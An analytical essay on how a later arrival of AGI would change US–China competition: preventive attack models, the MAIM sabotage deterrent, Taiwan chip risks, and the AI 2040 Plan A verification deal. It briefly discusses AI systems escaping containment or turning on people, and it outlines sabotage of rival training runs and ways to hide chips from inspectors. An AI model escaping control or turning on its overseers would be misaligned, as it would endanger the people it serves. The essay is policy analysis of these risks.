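Chinese scientists disagree more than American ones about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

If AGI arrives late and depends heavily on robots, one of China's main strengths, China's investment in factories and machines might turn out to have been the more direct route. If AI instead automates its own research inside a datacentre, China's robots will matter much less until after the decisive period.

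### Could Beijing change its mind by the 2030s?

China's current strategy is a poor guide to its strategy in 2035. The current Five-Year Plan ends in 2030, and the next will cover 2031–35. Xi Jinping will turn 82 in 2035, so someone else may be in charge. By then China will also know whether its chip programme has worked. This matters because racing is unattractive to a country with a fraction of its rival's compute, but becomes much more attractive once that country has nearly caught up.

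American behaviour could also push China into a race. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to compete if the idea of a race takes hold. If AGI arrives early, there is little time for this to happen. Chinese leaders might not take the idea seriously until American AI was already improving itself, and by then it could be too late to pool China's chips. Over ten years, they would have many more chances to notice a threat and respond.

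Gradual progress toward AGI could have the opposite effect. If AI improves steadily for a decade and neither country gains a decisive advantage from it, Chinese leaders may become more confident that following the US is good enough. A late but fast takeoff could then surprise them badly, as it does in Dean's fast branch. So a longer timeline makes China more likely to race mainly if there are clear warnings along the way.

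### Eight possible futures

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman treat it as uncertain whether AI will lead to superintelligence, whether a country that falls behind can easily catch up, and whether China is racing for the frontier. They call the alternative to superintelligence "bounded and jagged" AI, which would be impressive in some fields, poor in others, and eventually stop improving for a long time.

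Two answers to each of three questions make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds.

| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | What the essay expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | An arms race, with the strictest possible export controls and perhaps a US Manhattan Project |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | The United States stands alone and can afford to slow down for safety |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Superintelligence spreads widely, and the main task is to build defences |
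| Four | Yes | Easy | No | A short American monopoly, while China copies and sells cheaply |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | A long innovation race that rewards steady industrial policy |
| Six | No | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | A contest to spread each country's systems around the world first |
| Eight | No | Easy | No | Something like the competition over 5G phone networks |

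#### Which of them does a later AGI make more likely?

A late AGI scenario spans more than one row, because the answers change over time. If AGI arrives in 2037, the years before it could look like World Seven or Eight. American and Chinese companies would be selling similar products, and superintelligence would seem distant. In 2032, officials might not be able to tell whether they were in World Seven or in the early years of World Three.

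The later superintelligence comes within reach, the more likely World Three is at that point, with most of the added probability coming from World Two. China would have had more time to build its own chip industry, which makes catching up easier and racing more attractive. It would also have had more time to copy foreign research. The Austrian foreign policy institute oiip argues that open models have consistently caught up with the leading ones within months, but that whether this continues depends on how well the leading companies can protect their models.

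Sullivan and Feldman recommend thinking in probabilities but don't supply any, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that if AGI arrives in 2028, there is a 30% chance that catching up is easy and a 30% chance that China is racing. If the two are independent, World Two, where neither is true, has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and World Three, where both are true, has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If both chances are 60% for AGI in 2037, World Two falls to 16% and World Three rises to 36%.

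The two are probably linked, since success in chipmaking would raise both, and that would make World Three even more likely in the later case. According to the essay, chip controls would be essentially useless in World Three if China has its own supply. A policy built for World One could therefore be obsolete by the time AGI arrived.

A fast takeoff can reverse this result by making even a short lag very hard to close, so a late AGI could still produce World One. Takeoff speed matters as much as the essay's three questions, but the essay doesn't treat it as a separate question.

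Most of the table also rests on the assumption that the United States leads. Sullivan and Feldman briefly consider China reaching superintelligence first in World One, but they otherwise ask how well China can follow. In Dean's slow branch, the United States is the one that needs to catch up. That is unlikely in 2028 but much more likely in the late 2030s. The advice then changes, because if China might be ahead, the United States has more to gain from a world in which catching up is easy.

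### What if there is no finish line?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject the idea of a race. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow however good the technology is. Economists have found that electric power had little effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, partly because factories had to be redesigned around it.

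On this view, a country gains from AI gradually, by using it well, and if a rival builds a better model, the country has years to deal with what is a commercial problem. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

Chinese officials have made the same comparison. Transformer quotes an article by China's main economic planning body that compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI Plus is a sensible strategy and the American focus on building the best model is a mistake.

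The events of 2026 count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. Electricity never sped up the design of power stations nearly as much. Adoption has also been fast in places, with Anthropic's annualised revenue growing roughly tenfold a year for several years. And AI companies don't have to persuade a cautious hospital or rebuild a factory before they use AI in their own research, so the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest in the industry where acceleration matters most.

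Those obstacles still look real elsewhere. Robots fail at most everyday tasks, and Naam's data from OpenAI suggest that AI has improved more slowly at the actual work of OpenAI's staff than at tests. AI research could therefore accelerate while most of the economy changes slowly. A superintelligence might eventually find ways around slow institutions, but until then the country with more AI in its factories and armed forces would keep a real advantage.

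If AGI arrives in the 2030s, both theories will have time to be partly right. Ordinary adoption could decide which country is richer and better armed in 2034, and a fast takeoff could still overturn that result in 2035. Chinese leaders can also read METR's report, and if they come to believe that research is accelerating towards superintelligence, they can no longer count on having ten years to catch up in chips. Waiting then becomes much more dangerous.

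## Does more time make an attack or a war more likely?

Later AGI would make a sudden attack less tempting if power also shifted more slowly, but it would leave more years in which a war could start. It could also change which country is more tempted to attack. In the late 2020s China has more reason to fear being left behind, but by the late 2030s the United States could have more reason.

A preventive attack is one a country makes now because it expects to be weaker later. It can fall short of war; for example, a government might corrupt a rival's training run or cut the power to a datacentre, and then deny it.

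### Why would a declining country attack?

War destroys things that both sides want, so two countries that could foresee the likely result would both do better by agreeing to it without fighting. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that a rising country can't credibly promise to keep a deal. It can offer its rival good terms today, but the rival knows that it can demand better terms for itself once it is stronger.

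In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. The rising country then can't offer the declining one enough to make waiting worthwhile.

In a simple version, two countries divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and the winner of a war would get all of it from then on. The declining country's chance of winning is p_now this year and p_next from next year onwards. It would lose the equivalent of c years of the benefit by fighting. The discount factor δ is how much the country values next year compared with this year.

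1. If it attacks now, it can expect p_now/(1−δ) − c.
2. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole benefit, worth 1.
3. From next year, the rival won't accept less than it could win by fighting. That leaves the declining country with at most δ·p_next/(1−δ).

It attacks if the first amount is larger than the other two combined. Multiplying everything by (1−δ) gives the condition:

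p_now − δ·p_next > (1−δ)(1+c)

Here are two illustrative cases with δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1.

| Chance of winning | Left side | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.7 to 0.4 in one year | 0.34 | 0.11 | Attack |
| Falls from 0.7 to 0.67 in one year | 0.097 | 0.11 | A peaceful deal is possible |

If the second country keeps losing 0.03 a year, it also reaches 0.4, but only after ten years. At no point on the way is attacking better than the best deal its rival could offer. (Running the model in monthly steps gives the same two results.)

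The cost of war matters just as much. A value of 0.1 sets it at a tenth of one year's benefit, which is far too low for a war between nuclear powers. In the first case, attacking stops being worthwhile once the cost exceeds 2.4 years of benefit. Secret sabotage might have a cost as low as 0.1, so the model makes sabotage look much more likely than war. If the rival also bears a cost of 0.1, the threshold rises slightly, to 0.119, because a deal would then save more.

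The model omits allies, domestic politics and attacks that would only delay a rival for a year. It also assumes that both governments know the odds, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could believe it would win. The model therefore can't show whether an attack will happen, but it shows why the speed of a shift matters more than its total size.

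For AI, that speed depends mainly on takeoff. A country that expects its rival to reach superintelligence within a year is in the first row, whether the year is 2028 or 2038. A later date makes an attack or a war less likely only if takeoff is also slow, or if the losing side expects to keep some protection.

Nuclear weapons might provide that protection. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in an essay in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, the country that loses the race can still deter an invasion, and its position worsens much less than the first row assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country whose AI is only slightly better than its rival's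 may not be able to dominate that rival.

### Who would be tempted?

If AGI arrives before 2030, China fits the role of the declining country, because a fast American takeoff could leave it helpless within months. The leading country can also be tempted to attack. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese datacentres because the United States leads by only two months. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* considers how a country that had already built AGI would respond to a challenge to its new dominance.

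If AGI arrives in the late 2030s, the United States could be the country tempted to attack. American officials would have watched China's chip production catch up for years and might expect to fall behind permanently. According to the theory, they would be most tempted while the United States was still ahead. In Dean's slow branch, however, Washington steps up its sabotage only after China has taken the lead in chip production.

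Chips alone would probably not shift power fast enough to cause an attack. Suppose each country's chance of winning equals its share of their combined computing power. If the United States has twice as much as China and China's grows 30% a year faster, the American chance of winning falls from 67% to 61% in a year. In the model, that drop justifies an attack only if the losses from war are less than about a fifth of one year's benefit. A late, fast takeoff in China would be far more dangerous.

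The United States has been in a similar position before. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States did neither, and China and the Soviet Union both built large arsenals. These cases show that leaders and intellectuals can take preventive attack seriously without a government carrying it out. They are weak evidence about AGI, though, because a few Chinese bombs in 1964 did not threaten to make the United States powerless.

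#### Can a rising country start the war?

In these models, a rising country should keep the peace because waiting makes it stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak but rising countries have sometimes gone to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. A rising country can still fear that a stronger one will stop its growth. Japan, for example, attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after losing access to American oil.

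Export controls could put China in a milder version of that position. If China expects to make its own chips by the late 2030s, it has good reason to wait. It has less reason to wait if it thinks Washington is about to cut off its last sources of chipmaking equipment, or if American AI is advancing rapidly before Chinese factories are ready.

#### What do leaders have to believe?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make a preventive attack more or less likely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, sums up their answer to whether AGI makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". According to the newsletter, this creates a dilemma, because explaining powerful AI to policymakers might make them more willing to attack.

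Disbelief in superintelligence probably makes an attack or a war less likely at present. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no direct experience of it. They also find it hard to imagine a country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very rapidly. Ten more years of AI progress would give leaders much more evidence, which could alarm or reassure them.

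### Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent a race to superintelligence. They argue that a country can't tolerate a rival's rush to build it, because a rival that keeps control of its AI can dominate everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. They expect other countries to disable any such project before it is finished, and they think this prospect will deter countries from trying.

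They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. An attacker could escalate in steps:

1. It spies on the project's staff, communications and buildings.
2. It secretly damages the project by tampering with data or model weights, or by making chips fail more often.
3. It openly uses cyberattacks on datacentres or the power stations that supply them.
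4. It bombs those datacentres or power stations.
5. It attacks or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the major AI powers. They think bombing is probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default, and that the threat alone might lead countries to avoid provocative AI projects.

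#### What do critics say?

The political scientist Michael Mazarr criticises the idea in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND. He argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no obvious point at which to attack, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that each side would watch the other so nervously that it might strike by mistake.

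Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. The nuclear standoff was fairly stable because each side could still retaliate after being attacked, so neither could win by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could also block the attack. The deterrent would therefore be least reliable against a very fast takeoff, where the temptation to race is also greatest.

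Powell's model supports the worry about mistakes. A large advantage from striking first works like a sudden shift in power, because a country that waits risks letting its rival strike first. If striking first raises a country's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, very patient countries can't reach a stable deal unless war would destroy at least a sixth of what they are fighting over.

Cyberattacks avoid some of these objections because they kill few people and can pass for the ordinary failures that are common in training runs. But a victim that can't tell sabotage from a bug has no reason to stop, so the attack doesn't work as a deterrent. If the victim does detect the sabotage, it may retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that each side must know the other is ready to attack, and they want governments to explain the escalation steps in advance. Mazarr writes that neither government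 seems to be thinking in these terms so far.

### Would the threat still work in the 2030s?

The threat of bombing would probably weaken with time. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently protect a large above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. If an ordinary datacentre took two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten. That is too slow for a race ending in 2028, but a country that started in 2027 could finish before AGI arrived in 2038.

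Underground datacentres would have other weaknesses. Insiders and hackers could still reach the computers, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. The site would also be very hard to expand if the next model needed ten times as many chips. Countries could protect themselves in simpler ways, by spreading their chips over more places or by finding methods that need fewer of them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may eventually need less centralisation or less computing power.

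The effect on cyberattacks is harder to predict. AI that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps defenders repair them, and a decade is long enough to replace a lot of insecure equipment. More time would also help intelligence agencies recruit people inside rival projects.

Datacentres will also be doing more of the economy's ordinary work. By 2035 the same buildings might run hospitals, banks and factories as well as AI research. An attack on them would do much more harm to civilians and make retaliation more likely. That should make governments more reluctant to attack, but it would also make the threat of an attack less believable to a country determined to race.

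A deterrent that weakens gradually can also make an attack more likely. If the United States can stop a Chinese AI project in 2034 but expects China's main datacentre to be bombproof in 2036, it has a reason to strike before the datacentre opens. Construction may take eight years, but the United States would suddenly lose the ability to attack, as in the first row of the example. For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify their datacentres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

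Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, and the United States to disperse and harden its datacentres and prepare society for AI-related disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a version of this approach that also puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. The disagreement is largely about whether the greater danger is an unnecessary attack or an AI project that nobody can stop. Hardening datacentres helps with the first but makes the second worse.

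Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country total control. If he is right, a later date gives both countries time to become resilient, and neither ever faces a loss sudden enough to justify an attack. If progress is slow for a decade and then takeoff is fast, his approach leaves them with stronger defences but no agreed way to stop a dangerous project.

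#### Can a standoff last for decades?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". Powell describes one reason a long standoff could fail even if power stopped shifting. Deterrence costs money every year, and a successful war would end that expense.

President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state he worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely might lead to war or dictatorship. He wrote that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose.

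In a simple version of Powell's model with two very patient countries, at least one prefers war if war would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on deterrence. For example, if they spend 5%, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 4%. A nuclear war would destroy far more, which helps explain why Eisenhower's fear never came true. The argument is stronger for attacks that a government believes it can keep limited.

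### Does Taiwan become more or less dangerous?

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than modern AI and would remain if AI progress stopped. Chips change how much a blockade would hurt each side. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

In the late 2020s, a blockade would hurt American AI badly, since Taiwan makes most of its chips. But it would be a slow way to stop an American takeoff, because it would reduce the supply of new chips while datacentres kept running on the ones they already had. These illustrative figures show how the damage after a year depends on how fast the total stock of chips had been growing.

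| Growth in US computing power without a blockade | Blockade cuts new supply by 80% | Blockade cuts new supply by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year, the current rate for US chip output | 47% less than without it | 23% less |
| 1.3-fold a year, a possible rate for the 2030s | 18% less | 9% less |

The 80% column is close to the present situation. The 40% column matches the blockade in Dean's story, which happens after the United States has moved much of its chip production home. More American chip factories and slower growth would together cut the first-year damage from nearly half to less than a tenth.

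This would make a blockade less useful to China as a way to hurt American AI. It would also give the United States less reason to defend Taiwan for its chips, so China might find it easier to get away with a blockade. The outcome depends on which country stops needing Taiwan's chips first.

| | China still needs Taiwan's chips | China no longer needs them |
|---|---|---|
| **The US still needs Taiwan's chips** | A blockade hurts both countries | A blockade hurts mainly the US, so it is most useful to China |
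| **The US no longer needs them** | A blockade hurts mainly China | Chips give neither country much reason to start a war or avoid one |

The top-right case looks the most dangerous. Export controls have already moved China partway toward it by denying it most of the advanced AI chips that Taiwan makes. Selling China more American-designed chips would increase its dependence on Taiwan as long as TSMC made them. Thompson's worry about cutting China off is therefore stronger while the United States still relies on Taiwan.

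Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more AI chips in the United States to avoid this risk. Powell's theory suggests that this would also make it easier to compromise over Taiwan. Countries find it especially hard to compromise over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, because giving them up leaves a country weaker in the next dispute. While American AI depends on chips from Taiwan, accepting Chinese control of the island would give Beijing power over it. Making more chips in the United States would reduce that power.

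If both countries no longer need Taiwan's chips by the late 2030s, a war over chips should become less likely, but a war over Taiwan itself might not. Beijing would have less to lose economically from a war, and Washington would still care about its alliances and military position in Asia.

### How does a small yearly risk add up?

A longer wait also gives every other source of conflict more time to start a war. If the chance of war is r in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1−r)^n. With an illustrative yearly risk of 2%, that chance is about 6% over three years and 22% over 12. To keep the total at 6% over 12 years, the yearly risk would have to fall to about 0.5%.

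The yearly risk will probably change. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would speed up the automation of weapons, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. But governments also learn. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades developing ways to reduce the danger of nuclear war, and nobody has yet developed equivalents for AI.

The year of the takeoff may also be much more dangerous than the years before it. Suppose one world has two years with a 2% chance of war in each, then a fast takeoff with a 21% chance. Another has 11 years at 2%, then a slower takeoff with a 5% chance. The total risk is about 24% in both, because the nine extra years add about as much risk as the slower takeoff removes.

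Comparing 6% with 22% also overstates how much risk waiting adds. AGI would not necessarily end the danger of war. If it arrived in 2029 without settling the dispute over Taiwan, the US and China could still fight over the island in 2035. Waiting adds only the risk of wars that an earlier AGI would have prevented and wars that the longer race itself causes.

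## Would more time make a US–China agreement easier?

More time would make an agreement easier to negotiate and to check, but it would also give China less reason to sign one and both countries more places to hide chips. The extra time would help most if the two governments start counting chips before Chinese factories produce them in large numbers. By late November 2026, they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but had announced no limits on what either country may build.

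AGI could arrive in the late 2030s because it turns out to be hard to build, or because governments delay it. The most detailed plan for delaying it comes from forecasters who think it would otherwise arrive soon.

### What *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors (listed in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*) include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Romeo Dean, who wrote the 2032 story. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *Plan A* assumes that America makes wise choices, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

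Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. **New chips.** Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments tell them to supply licensed customers only, and both send inspectors.
2. **Existing chips.** Most are in datacentres too big to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC lead to most of the others. The authors estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of them.
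3. **Audited datacentres.** The chips go to licensed sites called "whitesites", where each country can inspect what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.
4. **A shared ceiling.** From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train better models at these sites. Both governments limit how capable the models may be, and raise the limit together.
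5. **A pause.** In the mid-2030s they stop near the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, inside datacentres built to stop them escaping.

Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AIs are aligned, the governments give them control over nuclear weapons and other means of breaking the deal. Humans continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

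*What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country puts its newest computers where the other can reach and destroy them, to discourage cheating on the deal. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants the deal to be reversible. If it collapsed after some years, the world might have 10 or 100 times as much compute as before, and a new race would go faster than the one the deal had stopped. Destroying the newer datacentres would put both countries roughly back where they were before the deal.

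The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new datacentre. Politics is the bigger obstacle, and the authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

### Why might China accept, and why only for a decade?

China has some of the same reasons to slow down as the United States. Its leaders may also fear social disruption or losing control of AI. China is also behind, so an enforced agreement to stay level would improve its position, according to the paper. Under the plan, AI companies publish their research, which would help Chinese companies catch up.

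On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the delay can't last much longer than a decade or two, partly because treaties break down. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

The authors estimate a roughly 48% chance that their own deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3% a year (1 − 0.52^(1/10)), and the chance of failure would be 28% within five years and 73% within 20. A deal that began in 2029 would have roughly even odds of reaching 2039 in good condition.

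Hidden chips are another limit. The authors calculate that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to become decisive. That figure looks cautious. Their supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting clear evidence. (This is an 80% range, and it assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that American officials do their job well.)

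But 1.5% of the world's chips is a much larger share of China's. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5% of Chinese chips, which doesn't follow. If China has 12% of the world's AI compute and all the missing chips are Chinese, China is hiding an eighth of its chips.

Better algorithms would make those chips more dangerous every year. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes ten times as much compute as the secret project has. If new algorithms halve the requirement every year, the project can train one in a little over three years. If they halve it every three years, the project needs ten. The plan therefore tries to slow algorithmic progress and get most AI improvement from additional chips.

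#### Is it safer to slow the chips instead?

*Additional research for Plan A* summarises Tom Davidson's objection that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because companies could quickly switch them to AI research if the rules broke down. A threat to destroy the newest datacentres would solve this only if governments carried it out in time.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, one contributor to the scenario says he would rather restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve. He thinks this could gain 15–30 years in many cases. It would leave less to seize if the deal collapsed, but more efficient algorithms would also help anyone with hidden chips. The AI Futures Project also included Plan S, a much longer halt to AI development, because its team thinks this might be better than Plan A.

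A different reader worries that researchers will find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, in which case counting datacentres would achieve very little. Kokotajlo is open to restricting what researchers may tell each other, but thinks such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

### Can Washington and Beijing accept the same terms?

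Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the AI 2040 plan persuades China by giving it American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, which Washington would refuse to give. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what each country gets.

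In a simple model, a country's choice between racing and a deal depends on its odds of winning and the danger of racing. Let winning be worth 1, and losing or catastrophe 0. If w is a country's chance of winning and q is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, racing is worth w(1 − q). An equal deal gives each country half the prize. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, so the deal is worth 0.5 × 0.85, or about 0.425, to each.

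With an illustrative 30% chance of catastrophe in a race, the gains from signing are:

| China's chance of winning the race | China's gain from an equal deal | America's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 80% | −0.14 | 0.29 |

The first row shows, in numbers, Friedman's objection that China would sign while it is behind but the United States would refuse. Both countries gain only in the middle row, so an equal deal could be easier to reach in the late 2030s if China has nearly caught up by then. If China pulls ahead, it would refuse instead.

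The gains near parity are small, however. If both governments are optimistic and each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, both refuse. The cost of letting foreign inspectors into military sites could also outweigh a gain of 0.08. (The model exaggerates the cost of losing, since a nuclear power could probably still protect itself.)

Beliefs about catastrophe matter even more. With an 80% chance of winning a race, the United States should sign only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe in that race is above about 47%. Kokotajlo thinks that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people, which helps explain why he sees a possible bargain where Friedman doesn't. Ten more years of AI accidents might bring American officials closer to his view, while ten years without them would probably move officials further from it.

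#### What would China want in the 2030s?

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on LessWrong, questions whether China would feel it needed rescuing. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation, robots and many other industries, and it might not believe that an eight-month lag in AI could ruin it. Kokotajlo conceded that his argument for why China would consent would be undermined if China caught up or didn't see the danger of being a few months behind. But he pointed out that Washington would then have more reason to want a deal.

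Friedman goes further, arguing that Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. A decade of steady progress towards making their own chips would make that choice more comfortable.

Equality in AI wouldn't keep the two countries equal in other ways, either. In Alexander's example, AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. The plan therefore confines this kind of growth to monitored economic zones, which the governments would also have to negotiate and inspect.

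#### Who settles disputes?

The LessWrong critique's most practical objection is that Plan A explains how to detect and punish a violation but hardly says who decides what counts as one. Governments would settle disputes by bargaining, and their final threat would be to destroy each other's datacentres. Radar can detect a nuclear missile, but a dangerous training run might be recognisable only to experts, and they might disagree. A country might also use a supposed AI danger as an excuse to cripple an economy more reliant on AI than its own.

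Kokotajlo answered that transparency would be a big improvement even without formal rules, and that he would welcome a better design. If AGI arrived later, there would be time to create one. The two governments could test procedures on small disputes before the whole economy depended on the chips at stake.

Friedman wants to proceed in that order, with narrow obligations and limited inspections first, and concessions that each country can take back. He also wants American legislation that survives a change of president. This could easily take ten years, which would probably be too late for AGI in 2028. *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending shows how little governments can settle in a few months.

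### Would the chips be easier to check in the 2030s?

The monitoring technology should certainly be better by then. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, found that with serious effort, countries could develop the ability to check each other's datacentres within a few years. In one scheme, simple devices record what the chips do, and a datacentre that both countries trust checks the records without revealing either country's secrets.

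According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a verification system might prove, for example, that a group of chips is only running models and not training them, or that a company is using a model that has passed agreed safety tests.

Ansari is less optimistic about treaties because the tools that treaties need most are the least developed. Power meters can already reveal a large datacentre, but on their own they can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the datacentre's owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to disguise the work.

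A counter built into each chip would be harder to fool. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on a chip. Each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of those on an Nvidia H100. Nvidia's chips already contain performance counters, but engineers designed them for finding bugs, and a government could probably tamper with them.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure counters and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work started in January 2027, the counters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If it started in January 2030, they would be in wide use between mid-2035 and the end of 2037. Ansari warns that such tools are practical only while chip production is concentrated in a few places, which may last only about as long as the work takes. With a three-year delay,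 the counters might therefore arrive after production has spread.

Friedman says the AI Futures Project's own assessment finds that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet and that core work is behind schedule or hasn't begun. Yet Plan A goes from prototypes to nearly complete monitoring in about three years. More time would answer much of this objection if somebody used it to build the equipment.

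#### More factories, more missing chips

More time would also make chips harder to trace. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists concentration as one reason compute is easy to verify, since only a few companies have enough of it to matter. In 2026, investigators could compare what Chinese companies declare with sales records from Taiwan and the United States. By the late 2030s, many chips in China could come from Chinese factories, leaving investigators with only Chinese records to check.

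Suppose investigators can trace 99% of the chips from the US supply chain but only 90% of those made in China. If Chinese factories made 3% of the world's stock, about 1.3% of all chips would be untraced. If they made half, 5.5% would be untraced, nearly four times the share Plan A allows for.

A deal is still possible, but China would have to let inspectors into its own factories, where they could count new chips as easily as in Taiwan. Chips made before the inspectors arrived would be harder to account for. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for monitoring existing datacentres, doesn't cover chip tracking because the solutions seem more political than technical.

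The total number of chips matters too. If the world's stock grew 40-fold, a hidden 1.5% of it would equal 60% of the AI chips that exist today. A secret project of that size would still be far behind the open ones, but it might be large enough to build something dangerous.

The two governments could reduce these problems by starting a chip register early. *Additional research for Plan A* says that secret projects are much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has automated coding. The Plan A scenario starts a year before that point, and an earlier start would be even safer. But it also predicts that political support will grow as AI affects the world more. If AGI arrives late, governments could be under little pressure to count chips during the years when counting them is easiest.

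### How does a negotiated delay differ from a technical one?

AGI might not exist in 2036 in either case, but the two countries would be in very different positions.

| | Governments delay AGI | The technology is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Why there is no AGI | Companies may not build it | Nobody yet knows how to build it |
| What a cheat gains | Possibly AGI within months | Little, until someone makes a breakthrough |
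| Where the chips are | Both governments know | Each government may know only about its own |
| What ends the delay | A joint decision, or the collapse of the deal | A discovery or enough compute, possibly without warning |
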